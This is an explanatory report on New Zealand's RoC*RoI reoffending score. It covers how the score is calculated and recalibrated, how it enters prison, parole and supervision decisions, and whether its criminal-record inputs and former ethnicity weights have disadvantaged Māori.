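# The RoC*RoI reoffending score in New Zealand: how it works, what it means for Māori, and how government algorithm reviews treated it

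## What does the RoC*RoI score predict, and how is it calculated?

New Zealand's Department of Corrections uses a statistical score called RoC*RoI to estimate how likely a person is to go to prison for a new offence within five years. The name stands for "risk of reconviction" multiplied by "risk of imprisonment". The score is a probability between 0 and 1, so of 100 people who score 0.5, about 50 are expected to be reconvicted and sentenced to prison in that time.

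Corrections runs the country's prisons and supervises people serving sentences in the community. It does not decide who goes to prison or for how long. In reply to an information request, the New Zealand Department of Corrections (2026) said it manages people at the direction of the courts and the New Zealand Parole Board. In 2024 it managed around 10,000 prisoners and 30,000 people in the community, according to doc.surf's *Department of Corrections New Zealand*. Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, are under a fifth of the population but a much larger share of the people Corrections manages. *Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples* (Coulter, Lloyd and Serin, 2023) analysed parole records for people who left prison between April 2010 and March 2012. Of the 3,421 with usable data, 1,812 (53%) were Māori. The score's accuracy therefore affects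 Māori more than any other group.

*Assessing risk of re-offending* describes how the score worked in February 2021, when its author, Johnston, headed Corrections' research team. Everyone who enters prison under sentence or starts a community sentence gets a score. The five years run from the release date for prisoners and from the start of the sentence for people on community sentences. Corrections sorts the scores into three risk bands. The table shows these bands and the distribution of scores among sentenced prisoners in 2003, calculated from counts in the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Risk of Re-offending*. The percentages exclude the quarter of those prisoners who had no score.

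| Score | Risk band | Men in prison, 2003 | Women in prison, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | Low | 21% | 42% |
| 0.3 to under 0.7 | Medium | 39% | 45% |
| 0.7 and over | High | 40% | 13% |

The score concerns convictions, and most offences never lead to one, so someone who offends often but is seldom caught can have a low score. *Reconviction Patterns of Released Prisoners* (Nadesu, 2007) cites victim surveys in which people reported only 35 to 40% of crimes to the police. It also cites police figures in which about 80% of reported violent offences were resolved, but as few as 20% of reported dishonesty offences.

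### Origin and design

Johnston dates the project to 1995, as a joint venture between Corrections' Psychological Service and the University of Canterbury's mathematics and statistics department. Corrections piloted the score in the late 1990s and put it into general use in 2001. Bakker, Riley and O'Malley (1999) give the technical account in *Risk of Reconviction*. They took the complete criminal histories of everyone convicted of an imprisonable offence in 1983, 1988 or 1989, about 133,000 people, from the government computer at Wanganui. (Johnston gives the last year as 1993, which cannot be right, because they extracted their final data towards the end of 1994 and needed five years of follow-up.) They noted that North American researchers considered 3,000 subjects a large study and lost track of people who moved to another state. A single national record of convictions avoided both problems.

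They based their case for a formula on many studies in which statistical scales predicted reoffending better than parole boards, psychologists and correctional officers did. But they also reported the view of two veterans of the field, Gottfredson and Gottfredson, that "the best available predictors are still quite poor", though better than predictions made without them.

The formula uses static factors, which are facts about a person's past that later effort cannot change. Critics already called these "tombstone" predictors, because an early first conviction counts against a person whatever he or she has done since. Canadian researchers had begun to add dynamic factors such as employment, drug use and criminal friends. Bakker and colleagues left these out, partly because they thought the link between such needs and later offending was still unclear. A practical problem probably mattered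 as much. Nobody recorded these factors consistently, so the team would have had to collect them from thousands of people and then wait years for the outcomes. They proposed assessing risk and need separately, using risk to decide who should have priority for rehabilitation and need to decide what the rehabilitation should address. Corrections later did something similar. Since April 2010, its supervising officers have rated changeable factors with a separate tool, the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR). According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Managing the risks of reoffending*, RoC*RoI identifies "who is likely to reoffend" and DRAOR indicates when.

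The score's designers wanted a probability because a yes-or-no prediction depends on an arbitrary cut-off and ignores the difference between someone just above it and someone far above it. For research, a probability also let Corrections match people who had taken a rehabilitation programme with others at the same risk who had not, and compare their outcomes. The designers expected that frontline staff would find probabilities hard to use and would need categories, so the score was given two cut-offs.

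### The variables

Bakker and colleagues built four groups of equations, including some for the seriousness of any new offence and the length of any new prison term. RoC*RoI uses two equations, one for reconviction and one for imprisonment among people who are reconvicted. Their main contents in 1999 were as follows.

| Type of variable | Reconviction equation | Imprisonment equation |
|---|---|---|
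| Person | Sex; one past court appearance or several | Sex; one past court appearance or several |
| Time free | Years out of prison since age 13; time free between the last two court appearances | The same two |
| Frequency | Number of court appearances; appearances per year | Number of convictions; appearances per year |
| Prison | None | Any past prison sentence; whether the latest conviction brought one |
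| Seriousness | Discounted total of past offences | Discounted total; average per conviction |
| Latest offence | Whether it was a driving offence | Whether it was a drug offence |

Both equations also had terms for ethnicity, which the score in use leaves out.

An offence's seriousness is the average number of days in prison that courts impose for it. The current justice-sector scale runs from near zero for minor offences to about 12,000 for murder, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Full list of justice sector seriousness scores released*, and converts home detention, community work and fines into equivalent days. The "discounted total" adds up the seriousness of a person's past offences, giving older ones less weight. Each step back to an earlier court appearance multiplies the value by 0.9 in the reconviction equation and by 0.4 in the imprisonment equation. An offence dealt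 with four appearances before the latest one therefore keeps 66% of its value in the reconviction equation and under 3% in the imprisonment equation. Through this variable, old offending has a lasting effect on the estimate of whether a person will be convicted again, but hardly any on the estimate of whether they will be imprisoned.

Published counts of the variables differ. *Trajectories of Change in Acute Dynamic Risk Ratings and Associated Risk* (Stone, Lloyd and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 items that a computer scores automatically, while Johnston refers to around 35 variables. Much of the gap probably comes from how items are counted, because the equations often give one item separate weights for men and women or for first-time and repeat offenders. Without the ethnicity terms, the two 1999 equations contain 34 separate weights. A law student's request, published as Grainger, in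 *RoC*Rol Formula and Briefings*, led Corrections to release the algorithm and then, in July 2013, the table of offence seriousness behind it.

### From variables to a probability

Each equation is a logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. The sum has the form

L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the person and each b is a weight estimated from the data. L is the natural logarithm of the odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

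For men with more than one past court appearance, for example, the weight on the logarithm of years free since age 13 is −0.8589. Doubling those years adds 0.693 to the logarithm, which changes L by −0.595 and multiplies the odds of reconviction by about 0.55. A probability of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to 0.69 (2.2 to 1), and a probability of 0.50 would fall to 0.36. For women with more than one past court appearance, the weight is −0.4614, so doubling the years multiplies the odds by about 0.73.

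These figures hold the other variables fixed, which is not entirely realistic. The yearly rate of court appearances divides appearances by those same years free, so a man who doubles his years free with no more appearances also halves his rate, which lowers his odds further. The example also shows that the tombstone complaint is only partly right. Years spent out of prison lower the score, but finishing a rehabilitation programme does not, because neither equation includes it.

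### Development and testing

To find the weights, Bakker and colleagues randomly divided the 1988 group of about 48,500 people into two halves. On one half, they tried a very large number of candidate variables using stepwise regression, which adds and drops variables according to how much they improve the fit. To keep the equations from growing too complex, they applied the Schwarz criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for each extra variable. Then they tested the results on the other half and removed whatever no longer helped. The developers of many earlier scales had skipped this step. A formula looks more accurate than it is when tested on the data used to build it, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in those data.

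The last test used people convicted in 1983 and 1989, whose data had not been used to develop the equations. In the 1989 group, close to 20% of those with a predicted reconviction probability of 0.2 were reconvicted, as were close to 80% of those at 0.8. The imprisonment equation was "reasonably accurate" over its whole range. The 1983 group was the harder test because new legislation in 1985 and 1987 changed sentencing between that year and the year of the development data, which was only one year away from 1989. The equations reportedly did as well on the 1983 group, but the published graphs cover only 1989.

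### Why the two risks are multiplied

The score is the product of the two results:

RoC*RoI = P(reconvicted) × P(imprisoned | reconvicted)

The vertical bar means "given that". Bakker and colleagues estimated the imprisonment equation only on people who had been reconvicted, so RoI is the chance of imprisonment if a person is reconvicted, not the overall chance of imprisonment. The multiplication depends on this, because the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, even when the two are closely linked.

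People with different risks can get the same score. Suppose one man has a 0.8 chance of reconviction and, if reconvicted, a 0.6 chance of prison. Another has a 0.6 chance of reconviction and, if reconvicted, a 0.8 chance of prison. Both score 0.48, which is in the medium band. The first man will probably be reconvicted, quite possibly for something a judge would deal with in the community. The second is less likely to be reconvicted, but would usually go to prison if he were. Bakker and colleagues considered it a strength of their design that it kept these two profiles apart, since they might call for different decisions, but the single score does not distinguish between them.

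The explanatory notes in the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Risk of Reconviction* (1999) give the example of a person with a 90% chance of reconviction and a 10% chance of prison if reconvicted, whose combined figure is 9%. A long record of petty offending was meant to produce a low score, because Corrections wanted to direct its effort at serious reoffending and used imprisonment as the measure of it. That measure is imperfect because imprisonment depends on judges and statutes as well as on the offence. A change in sentencing can therefore make the score wrong even if people's behaviour stays the same.

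The same notes list results that staff found odd. Repeat drink-drivers scored low or medium because few of them had been to prison when the data were gathered, before sentencing became stricter. Men who offend sexually against children often scored very low. Those low scores are consistent with recorded outcomes. *Reconviction patterns of released prisoners* (Nadesu, 2009) found that 21% of people released after such offences were back in prison within five years, compared with 52% of all released prisoners. The notes attribute the low scores to the long gaps between such offences, and add that the offending may go undetected for long periods. Corrections still generally classed these men as high risk because the offence is so serious and can devastate victims. The score also takes no account of Youth Court histories, and Corrections' computer system could not calculate the seriousness of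 overseas convictions. In such cases staff could consider a professional override, a reasoned decision to treat the risk as higher or lower than the score.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates, so about 40% of people with a score of 0.4 should go to prison. Discrimination is the ability to rank people by risk, so that those who go to prison tend to have higher scores than those who do not. Halving every score in a calibrated model would make the predictions too low but leave the ranking unchanged.

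The usual measure of how well a score ranks people by risk is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who returned to prison had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stone and colleagues give an AUC of 0.76 for RoC*RoI, which they credit to a 2007 report by Nadesu. By the benchmarks that Coulter and colleagues use, 0.71 is already a large effect, and the subscales of DRAOR have had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.70 in studies of general reoffending. But an AUC of 0.76 also means that in roughly one pair out of four, the person who did not return to prison had the higher score. The 0.76 figure also dates from well before Corrections revised the weights.

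Early evidence on the score's calibration is weaker than Corrections' wording suggests. *Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis*, by the New Zealand Department of Corrections, reports an "almost perfect correlation" between scores and outcomes for people who left prison or began community sentences in 2003/04. The comparison appeared in the 2004/05 annual report, when nobody in that group could have been followed for much more than two years. It therefore shows that people with higher scores had higher rates of those outcomes, but it cannot show that 40% of people who scored 0.4 went to prison within five years.

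If every prisoner with a score in the 2003 figures sat at the middle of their tenth of the scale, the average score would be about 0.56, not far from the 52% in Nadesu's five-year follow-up of people released in 2002/03. This is reassuring but only a rough check, because a count of people in prison on one day includes more long-serving prisoners than a year's releases do. Johnston offers firmer evidence, finding that the score remained "remarkably accurate" for released prisoners into the late 2010s.

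### The loss of accuracy and the recalibration

The score overestimated risk for people on community sentences. In Johnston's example of 100 such people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the formula predicted that 45 would be reconvicted and imprisoned within five years, but only about half that number were. The gap was widest in the middle of the scale and larger for some offences, including burglary and driving offences.

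The formula still used weights from the 1980s, but policing and sentencing had changed since then. Police had begun pursuing drunk drivers much more aggressively, and a law change in the mid-2000s made drunk drivers more likely to go to prison. In October 2007, new community sentences gave judges an alternative to prison for moderately serious offences. Over 25 years, the five-year imprisonment rate fell for people starting community sentences, while the rate for released prisoners stayed roughly flat and then rose slightly after 2010.

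The formula's probabilities became less accurate for people on community sentences but not for released prisoners, so it no longer ranked the two groups correctly against each other. Bakker and colleagues had foreseen some drift but expected the ranking to hold. A person on a community sentence with a score of 0.45 had a real risk of perhaps 0.22, yet the formula ranked them above a released prisoner with a score of 0.30, whose real risk was higher. It also put the person on the community sentence in the medium band when their real risk belonged in the low band. Johnston thought the practical harm was slight, at worst a rehabilitation programme that a more accurate score would not have required.

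Corrections' statisticians then recalibrated the formula by re-estimating its weights from newer data. They used about 40,000 people who had left prison or started a community sentence in 2011, with five years of reconviction history for each. They kept the same variables but gave more weight to prior convictions, the seriousness of past offending, and the rate of offending, including the time between a person's two most recent sentences. They gave less weight to driving and drug offences. Johnston reports the direction of these changes but not the new weights, so outsiders cannot calculate the revised score as they can with the 1999 equations.

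Academics at the University of Canterbury and an analyst at a Wellington consultancy reviewed the work. One of them, Randolph Grace, concluded in an unpublished 2018 report for Corrections that the results were "independently replicable", the predictions were accurate, and the new version improved on the old. The review was a real check on the statistics, but Johnston's article gives no AUC for the revised score and no table comparing predicted with actual rates for any group, including people on community sentences.

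Corrections then recalculated the score of every person it was managing. Some prisoners moved to a new band, for example when their score fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and staff assessed these cases individually. In February 2021 the rollout was still under way, and Johnston knew of no complaints or significant problems. The new weights reflect what police and courts did between 2011 and about 2016, so they were already somewhat dated by then.

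Corrections was also considering a change from three bands to five, which Johnston described as international best practice. Lloyd and Serin tested a five-level scheme of this kind on 440 people on parole in New Zealand. When they combined static scores with case managers' ratings of changeable factors, reoffending rates matched the scheme's proposed rates more closely for people at average and lower risk, but less closely for people at higher risk.

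Any future check of the score's calibration will need five-year outcomes. In June 2026 the New Zealand Department of Corrections told a member of the public that it measures reoffending at 12 and 24 months and does not analyse reoffending rates within five years of release.

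## Which sentencing, prison and parole decisions does the score influence?

Corrections listed the score's uses in a 2018 submission to a government review of algorithms, published in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Assessment* (2018). The score is one of several considerations in deciding how intensively to manage someone on a community sentence, who can enter a rehabilitation programme, what security classification a prisoner gets and whether a prisoner is suitable for parole. Corrections did not list sentencing as one of the score's uses.

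### Sentencing

In a 2002 claim to the Waitangi Tribunal (the standing commission on Crown breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi), Tom Hemopo said that the score affected sentences. Johnston wrote in 2021 that scores "are not reported to sentencing judges when someone is reconvicted", but did not say when that practice began, so the article does not establish whether Hemopo was right.

Johnston's statement also does not rule out the score influencing sentences indirectly. Before sentencing, judges often read a pre-sentence report from Corrections, whose staff have access to the score. A report writer who has seen a score of 0.75 could call a defendant high risk without giving the number, and could recommend a stricter sentence because of it. The same article mentions that Corrections trains frontline staff to prepare reports that "include risk data" and to explain how the data affect their recommendations,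 but it does not specify whether those reports go to the courts, the Parole Board or both. On Corrections' account, judges in 2021 did not see the score itself, but they may have read opinions that were partly based on it.

Judges receive far more detail when they consider preventive detention, an indefinite prison sentence that ends only if the Parole Board grants release. The law requires them to consider reports from at least two health assessors, usually psychologists or psychiatrists, on how likely the person is to commit another serious sexual or violent offence. In May 2026, the High Court judge in *R v Taylor* (Grice, 2026) had two such reports on a man whom a jury had found guilty of rape, as well as Corrections' pre-sentence report. The reports gave his chance of reoffending as 8.4 to 10.1% within five years on one test, the Static-99R, and 38.3 to 51.4% over ten years without meaningful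 treatment on another, the VRS-SO. One assessor cautioned that he could not identify the probability that a particular individual would reoffend. The judgment does not mention RoC*RoI. Grice imposed a fixed term, partly because the man's rehabilitation had "barely started".

In *R v Hoggart*, another High Court judge, Downs (2026), resentenced a man who had spent most of two decades in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed his preventive detention. A Corrections psychologist considered him at least a high risk for further serious violence, while a psychiatrist saw no basis for that conclusion. Downs followed the balance of the expert evidence and imposed a fixed term that the man had already served. The judgment names no score or test behind the psychologist's opinion, so it is unclear whether RoC*RoI contributed to it. Any indirect influence on ordinary sentences would be just as hard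 to see, and most defendants, unlike this man, do not have five expert reports to compare.

Extended supervision orders, which let Corrections supervise some people for up to ten years after a fixed sentence ends, raise the same issue. In 2022 a High Court judge made one against Basil Mist, relying on a psychologist's report that Corrections had commissioned. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in *Mist v Chief Executive of the Department of Corrections* (Moore, 2023), but repeated an earlier warning that judges need not "rubber stamp" such opinions.

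Psychologists have good reason to use other tests in these cases. To make an extended supervision order, a court must find a high risk of a serious sexual offence or a very high risk of a serious violent one, whereas RoC*RoI estimates the chance of prison for any new offence. The tests also label risk differently. The Static-99R put the man in *R v Taylor* at "above average" risk, with a five-year figure of about 10%. A RoC*RoI score of 10% would fall well inside the low band.

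These judgments give Johnston's statement limited support, because none of the percentages the judge received in *R v Taylor* came from RoC*RoI. They also show that New Zealand judges sometimes have statistical estimates of risk when they sentence.

### Security classification and programmes

The score has a more direct role in prison. The Department of Corrections' *Post-sentencing processes*, written no earlier than mid-2007, contrasts the discretion of police and courts with security classification and programme referrals in prison, which it describes as "much more constrained by explicit and objective criteria such as risk scores". Johnston considered individual scores less influential by 2021, because staff then had other assessments to draw on. Neither account gives the score's weight in a classification, so it is unclear how often a different score would change a prisoner's security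 class.

The score affects access to programmes more directly, and Johnston calls it "a determinant of programme eligibility". A high score can help a prisoner get a place, because Corrections directs its most intensive programmes at people with high scores. Someone at 0.75 has a better claim to a place than someone at 0.65. A high score also makes the programme harder to avoid when the prisoner applies for parole.

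### Parole

A prisoner can normally seek parole after serving a third of the sentence, unless the court has set a longer minimum. The Parole Board, which is separate from Corrections, can grant parole only if satisfied that the person would not pose an undue risk to the safety of the community. The Board sees the RoC*RoI score, which Johnston describes as "simply one of a number of considerations".

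That description leaves out an indirect way the score can delay release. According to Corrections' submission on data.govt.nz, a score above 0.7 leads to designation as a high-risk offender, which "creates expectations around completion of high-intensity rehabilitation programmes". A prisoner who has not finished one by the hearing has not met the expectation, whether because he refused, because he was on a waiting list or because the programme started too late. The Board may then want him to finish the programme before release, and he has to wait for a place. In such a case the score has delayed his release even if no Board member gave the number itself any weight.

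Parts of this sequence appear in the court judgments. In *R v Taylor*, the defence lawyer opposed a minimum prison term because it would delay the defendant's eligibility for programmes. A psychologist thought his motives for wanting treatment might be "mixed", since taking part would improve his chances of parole. Mist asked to join a treatment programme a year before his release, but Corrections advised that there was not enough time to complete it. He had completed none of the programmes offered to him over two decades in prison, so his case does not clearly show the effect of a missing place. The lack of treatment did not delay his release, because he was reaching the end of his sentence. He left prison untreated and went straight onto the supervision order. Corrections' submission does not include the number of high-risk prisoners who reach a parole hearing without having been able to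 start the programme expected of them, which would show how much the 0.7 threshold matters.

#### Challenges in court

Prisoners have contested their scores, particularly in parole cases. Corrections told the 2018 review that all such challenges had ended "without any judicial criticism" of its method. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the method is sound, because a court reviewing a Parole Board decision mainly considers whether the Board acted lawfully. It can decide that without examining how Corrections estimated the risk.

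Reported challenges to the Board have concerned issues other than the score. *Miller v New Zealand (2017)*, a decision of a United Nations human rights committee, recounts how the Board twice refused a man parole without giving reasons, then issued an order allowing it to postpone his next consideration for up to three years. In December 2003 the High Court found that the evidence justified only a shorter postponement. That ruling was close to the question of risk but did not concern a formula. *Mass murderer alleges bias, succeeds in challenge to Parole Board decision* (Longdill, 2024) reports that a man serving life for seven killings won a later case because a psychiatrist on the Board had dealt with him before, which raised a question of apparent bias.

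*Grinder v New Zealand Parole Board* (Gwyn, 2022) was more closely related to the use of risk assessments. A man on parole from preventive detention argued, among other things, that the Board had given the wrong weight to expert assessments. But the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2025) took on the case to decide how the Board should approach special release conditions. None of these cases contradicts Corrections' statement or amounts to a judicial endorsement of RoC*RoI.

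#### Publication of decisions

The New Zealand Parole Board no longer publishes its written decisions, which might show how it uses the score. According to its *Decisions* page, until May 2025 the Board posted decisions that the media had requested. It stopped after a review that month, while it investigated unspecified "matters that needed to be addressed". Anyone can still request a decision under the Official Information Act, and the Board weighs the public interest against privacy case by case.

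In a July 2026 post on the opinion site Kiwiblog, *Why has the Parole Board stopped publishing decisions?*, Farrar (2026) complained about the halt in publication and said the Board had earlier stopped stating RoC*RoI scores in its decisions. The Board's own notice confirms the halt but does not mention scores, so Farrar is the only source for the second claim.

Even the old practice would not have allowed a fair test of the score's influence, because journalists tend to ask about notorious prisoners. The New Zealand Parole Board's *Media presence at hearings policy* (2026), adopted in June, also lets the Board bar journalists at hearings from reporting the contents of psychological reports, though it should first hear from the journalist and from the prisoner or the prisoner's lawyer.

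### Supervision in the community

The score helps determine how intensively probation officers manage people on community sentences. Johnston thinks errors do little harm here because community management involves no decision comparable to a parole hearing.

That seems too generous. If the score affects how intensively people are managed, as Corrections told the 2018 review, an inflated score can also mean more appointments and closer checks than a person's real risk justifies. Closer checks give officers more chances to discover a breach. The formula did overestimate risk for people on community sentences before it was recalibrated.

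### The feedback loop

Johnston describes a possible "vicious cycle" in which a high score leads to a more severe sentence, which raises the next score and leads to a still more severe sentence. A severe sentence does raise the next score, because past prison sentences count in the imprisonment equation. Corrections' 2018 list of variables also includes the longest sentence a person has received and their total time in prison.

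Time in prison also raises the estimated risk of reconviction, because both equations include the number of years spent free since age 13. Suppose two men aged 33 have several past court appearances, but one has never been in prison and the other has spent four years there. The first has 20 years free and the second has 16. With the 1999 weights, and everything else equal, the second man's odds of reconviction are about 21% higher, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.55. An unusually harsh sentence does not make a person's offence count as more serious, however, because the seriousness variable uses an average for each type of offence.

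Corrections replies that judges do not see the score. This breaks the loop at sentencing if report writers do not pass on the score's substance in words. But the loop can still operate through parole, where Johnston acknowledges that a high score could reduce the chance of early release. If the Board keeps a prisoner in for two more years, that adds two years to their total time in prison and none to their time free. Any later score will then be higher than if they had been released earlier and had not reoffended. This loop is probably weaker than one through sentencing, since parole can only change how much of an existing sentence a person serves in prison.

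### Overrides and other assessments

A case manager, probation officer or psychologist can make a professional override when information outside the formula strongly suggests the score is wrong. The reasons usually come from other assessments, and Johnston's article lists five such assessments.

| Assessment | Use |
|---|---|
| DRAOR | Probation officers' continuing assessment of risk |
| SDAC (Structured Dynamic Assessment for Case Management) | Case management in prison |
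| VRS (Violence Risk Scale) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| ASRS (Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale) | Risk of sexual reoffending |
| ASSIST (Alcohol and Substance Involvement Screening Test) | Need for alcohol or drug treatment |

Johnston says staff use overrides "mainly to permit entry to certain rehabilitative programmes". If those programmes are for high-risk people, most overrides presumably raise the rating. A higher rating would help a prisoner who wants treatment, but it could also count against them at a parole hearing.

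Corrections' public accounts describe the override procedure only vaguely and give no figures on how often staff override scores or in which direction. In a November 2018 request, *Roc*roi override*, Jackman asked Corrections how far an override could move a score, who could decide one was needed and whether the same person could authorise the new rating. The request site lists the outcome as partially successful. Jackman did not ask for figures, and without them nobody outside Corrections can tell whether overrides correct many scores or few, or whether staff raise ratings more often for some groups than for others.

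## Has the score disadvantaged Māori?

The formula that Bakker and colleagues published in 1999 gave Māori higher scores than Europeans with the same criminal record. Corrections later removed ethnicity from the formula. Whether the score still disadvantages Māori depends mainly on the criminal records it uses and on how well it predicts reoffending among Māori.

### The ethnicity weights

The conviction data recorded each person's race, which Bakker and colleagues sorted into Caucasian, Māori, Polynesian and other. For people with more than one past court appearance, the weight in the reconviction equation was 0.7792 for Māori and 0.5169 for Caucasian, a difference that multiplies the odds of reconviction by about 1.30. Ethnicity had a larger effect for people with the least court history, those with only one past appearance. Their weights were 1.5413 for Māori and 1.1287 for Caucasian,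 a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1.51.

In the imprisonment equation, the weights were −0.0285 for Māori and −0.2410 for "Caucasian", so the predicted odds of prison were about 24% higher for Māori than for Europeans when the other variables were equal. Neither weight was statistically significant, but those tests compared each group with the "other" category. The published table has no direct test of Māori against Europeans, so the 24% difference could be real or due to chance.

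Suppose a European man with several past court appearances has a 0.60 chance of reconviction and a 0.45 chance of prison if reconvicted. His score is 0.27, in the low band. For a Māori man with an identical record, the probabilities are about 0.66 and 0.50, and the score is 0.33, in the medium band. The same can happen at the upper cut-off, where probabilities of 0.87 and 0.78 (a score of 0.68) become about 0.90 and 0.81 (a score of 0.73). These illustrative figures are based on the published weights but omit some small terms that combine sex and ethnicity. They also use the present risk bands, which Johnston dates to around 2006, so they don't show how Corrections classified anyone in 2001.

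The weights arose because courts had reconvicted Māori more often than Europeans who matched them on the other variables. Ignoring this difference would have made the forecasts slightly too low for Māori and slightly too high for Europeans, but including it gave people with the same record different scores because of their ethnicity.

### The claim to the Waitangi Tribunal

Tom Hemopo, a probation officer in Napier, objected when Corrections introduced the system in 2001. The NZ Herald reported that his superiors warned him he could be disciplined if he refused to attend training in it. In 2002 he took a claim (Wai 1024) to the Waitangi Tribunal on behalf of Ngāti Kahungunu, one of the country's largest iwi (tribes).

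The claim also concerned a second tool, the Māori Culture-Related Needs assessment (MaCRNs), which staff used only with people who identified as Māori and had at least a medium risk of reoffending. It was meant to find cultural factors behind a person's offending. One question was whether an inability to cope with negative feelings about cultural differences had made an assault more likely, after a barman seemed to keep the person waiting because they were Māori. Hemopo's lawyer argued that the tool distorted Māori culture. If ethnicity raised a person's RoC*RoI score to medium risk, the higher score could also lead to a MaCRNs assessment.

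The hearing was delayed while Corrections reviewed the system and neutralised the ethnicity variable before it took place in December 2004. According to the Tribunal's summary, reproduced in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005), Hemopo then put less emphasis on RoC*RoI. The Tribunal therefore probably heard less argument about the version he had complained of than it would have in 2002.

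The Tribunal reported in October 2005. A claim must prove both a breach of Treaty principles and prejudice, meaning harm to Māori from a Crown act or policy. According to the summary, the Tribunal found no evidence that RoC*RoI had prejudiced any Māori individual or group. Some of the score's effects were uncertain, but the Tribunal did not consider them "likely" to cause disadvantage, the test in the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975.

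The Tribunal criticised how Corrections had developed the score. Johnston quotes it as calling the failure to consult Māori adequately "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles", but finding that it had "not been established that prejudice flows from the operation of RoC*RoI". The press summary mentions poor consultation only in connection with MaCRNs, so it omits this criticism of RoC*RoI.

The Tribunal was more doubtful about MaCRNs. It thought the tool was unlikely to have led to longer sentences, but could not determine whether it caused other harm, and wanted an urgent independent evaluation. The Department of Corrections' *2.4 Post-sentencing processes* describes a June 2007 investigation, which found that MaCRNs seemed to motivate some people but that assessments did not necessarily lead to any action. Corrections later dropped the tool.

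Corrections' chief executive, Barry Matthews, said he was pleased that the Tribunal had "found no prejudice" in the use of RoC*RoI, according to Scoop's *Corrections welcomes Waitangi Tribunal decision*. The passage Johnston quotes is more cautious. A claimant can fail to establish harm because there was none or because nobody has collected the evidence to show it.

The period from 2001 until Corrections neutralised the ethnicity variable is the least clear. Neither the summary nor Johnston gives the number of Māori whom the ethnicity weights moved into a higher band. The NZ Herald also reported that staff assessed everyone found guilty for a pre-sentence report. If so, the weights could have reached judges through that report. But the newspaper seems to describe the two tools as one, since it mentions answers to about 90 criteria, whereas a computer calculates RoC*RoI from existing records.

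### What Corrections found when it removed ethnicity

Corrections described the removal of ethnicity around 2007 in a paper on possible bias in the justice system. Corrections' *2.5 Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* reports that setting ethnicity to zero reduced the formula's overall accuracy by 2%. After Corrections updated the model with more recent reconviction data, it could remove ethnicity entirely "without any measurable loss in accuracy".

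The 2% figure is hard to interpret. In the 1999 equations, setting every ethnicity term to zero treats a person as "other". For people with several past appearances, this lowers the calculated odds of reconviction by about 40% for Europeans and 54% for Māori. Unless Corrections also adjusted the constants, the test removed the difference between groups but also made everyone's probability too low. The paper does not define "accuracy", so it is unclear how much this affected the result.

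The later finding is more useful because Corrections had re-estimated the model on newer data, but it has two possible explanations. Ethnicity may have added nothing once the formula accounted for the rest of a person's record, or other variables that differ between Māori and Europeans, such as the number of court appearances, may have absorbed some of its predictive effect. Overall accuracy is also a blunt measure, since a term can change many people's scores by a few points and barely affect how well the formula ranks them.

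The update is also puzzling because Johnston's history of the formula mentions none between the original data and the recalibration on people released or sentenced in 2011. The 2007 account has no published table of weights, so outsiders cannot check the claim that ethnicity made no difference.

Corrections nevertheless concluded that if ethnicity does not improve the prediction, judges must be about equally likely to imprison people with similar offences and records, whatever their ethnicity. That conclusion is too strong, because ethnicity could affect judges' decisions in a minority of cases without measurably changing the accuracy of a national formula. The comparison also takes each person's past convictions and prison terms as given, although earlier unequal treatment may have produced some of them.

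### Unequal treatment before conviction

The formula starts from convictions and does not account for what happened before them. If police stop and prosecute Māori more readily than Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) for the same conduct, Māori acquire longer records, which the formula treats as a sign of higher risk. Johnston acknowledges that racial profiling can raise scores in this way and that New Zealand Police have admitted that bias has affected their front-line practice.

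The Understanding Policing Delivery research programme found that Māori were 11% more likely to be prosecuted than Pākehā when other factors were held constant. *Māori face harsher sentences than NZ Europeans for similar drink-driving offences*, an article by researchers that RNZ published in November 2025, cites this finding. It also compares sentences for nearly identical first-time drink-driving offences and reports that Māori received harsher ones.

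The difference in prosecutions probably affects the score more. A conviction that a Pākehā driver would have avoided would raise the score, but a heavier fine for a first drink-driving offence would leave it unchanged, because seriousness is an average for each type of offence.

The 1999 weights allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a man has spent 15 years free since age 13, has ten court appearances and has never been to prison. His chance of reconviction is 0.60 and his chance of prison if reconvicted is 0.45, so his score is 0.27. An 11% higher chance of prosecution would, over time, add about one appearance to his ten. If his convictions rise in proportion and everything else stays the same, an eleventh appearance raises his score to about 0.29. That increase is about a third of the increase from the old ethnicity weights in the earlier example.

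If the extra appearance also brought his first prison sentence, the score would rise to about 0.39. The two prison variables in the imprisonment equation together nearly double the odds. So small differences in prosecution probably change the score little by themselves, but much more when they lead to prison. Corrections has since changed the weights, so the present effects may differ.

Bias of this kind also distorts any test of the score. The score predicts another conviction followed by prison, which also depends on police and courts. If police watch Māori more closely after release, more Māori will be reconvicted, and a high score will look accurate even if they behaved no worse than Pākehā with lower scores. The distortion is probably smaller for serious violence, where police have less discretion about whether to prosecute, than for minor offences. Conviction data alone cannot show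 how large the distortion is.

### Accuracy for Māori

Corrections' main reply is that RoC*RoI is accurate for Māori. Johnston wrote in 2021 that it "performs very well in terms of accuracy" for them, but gave no figures by ethnicity. Corrections promised to recalibrate it further to keep it accurate for Māori, and invited Māori academics to advise on its risks and monitor its use. Randolph Grace's unpublished 2018 review supports the new model's accuracy overall, but the passages Johnston quotes do not mention Māori.

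In 2023, Coulter and colleagues knew of no publicly available, peer-reviewed study that had validated a risk tool specifically for Māori or compared its performance between Māori and other groups. This is surprising because Māori are often the largest group in New Zealand studies of these tools, so the data for a comparison already exist.

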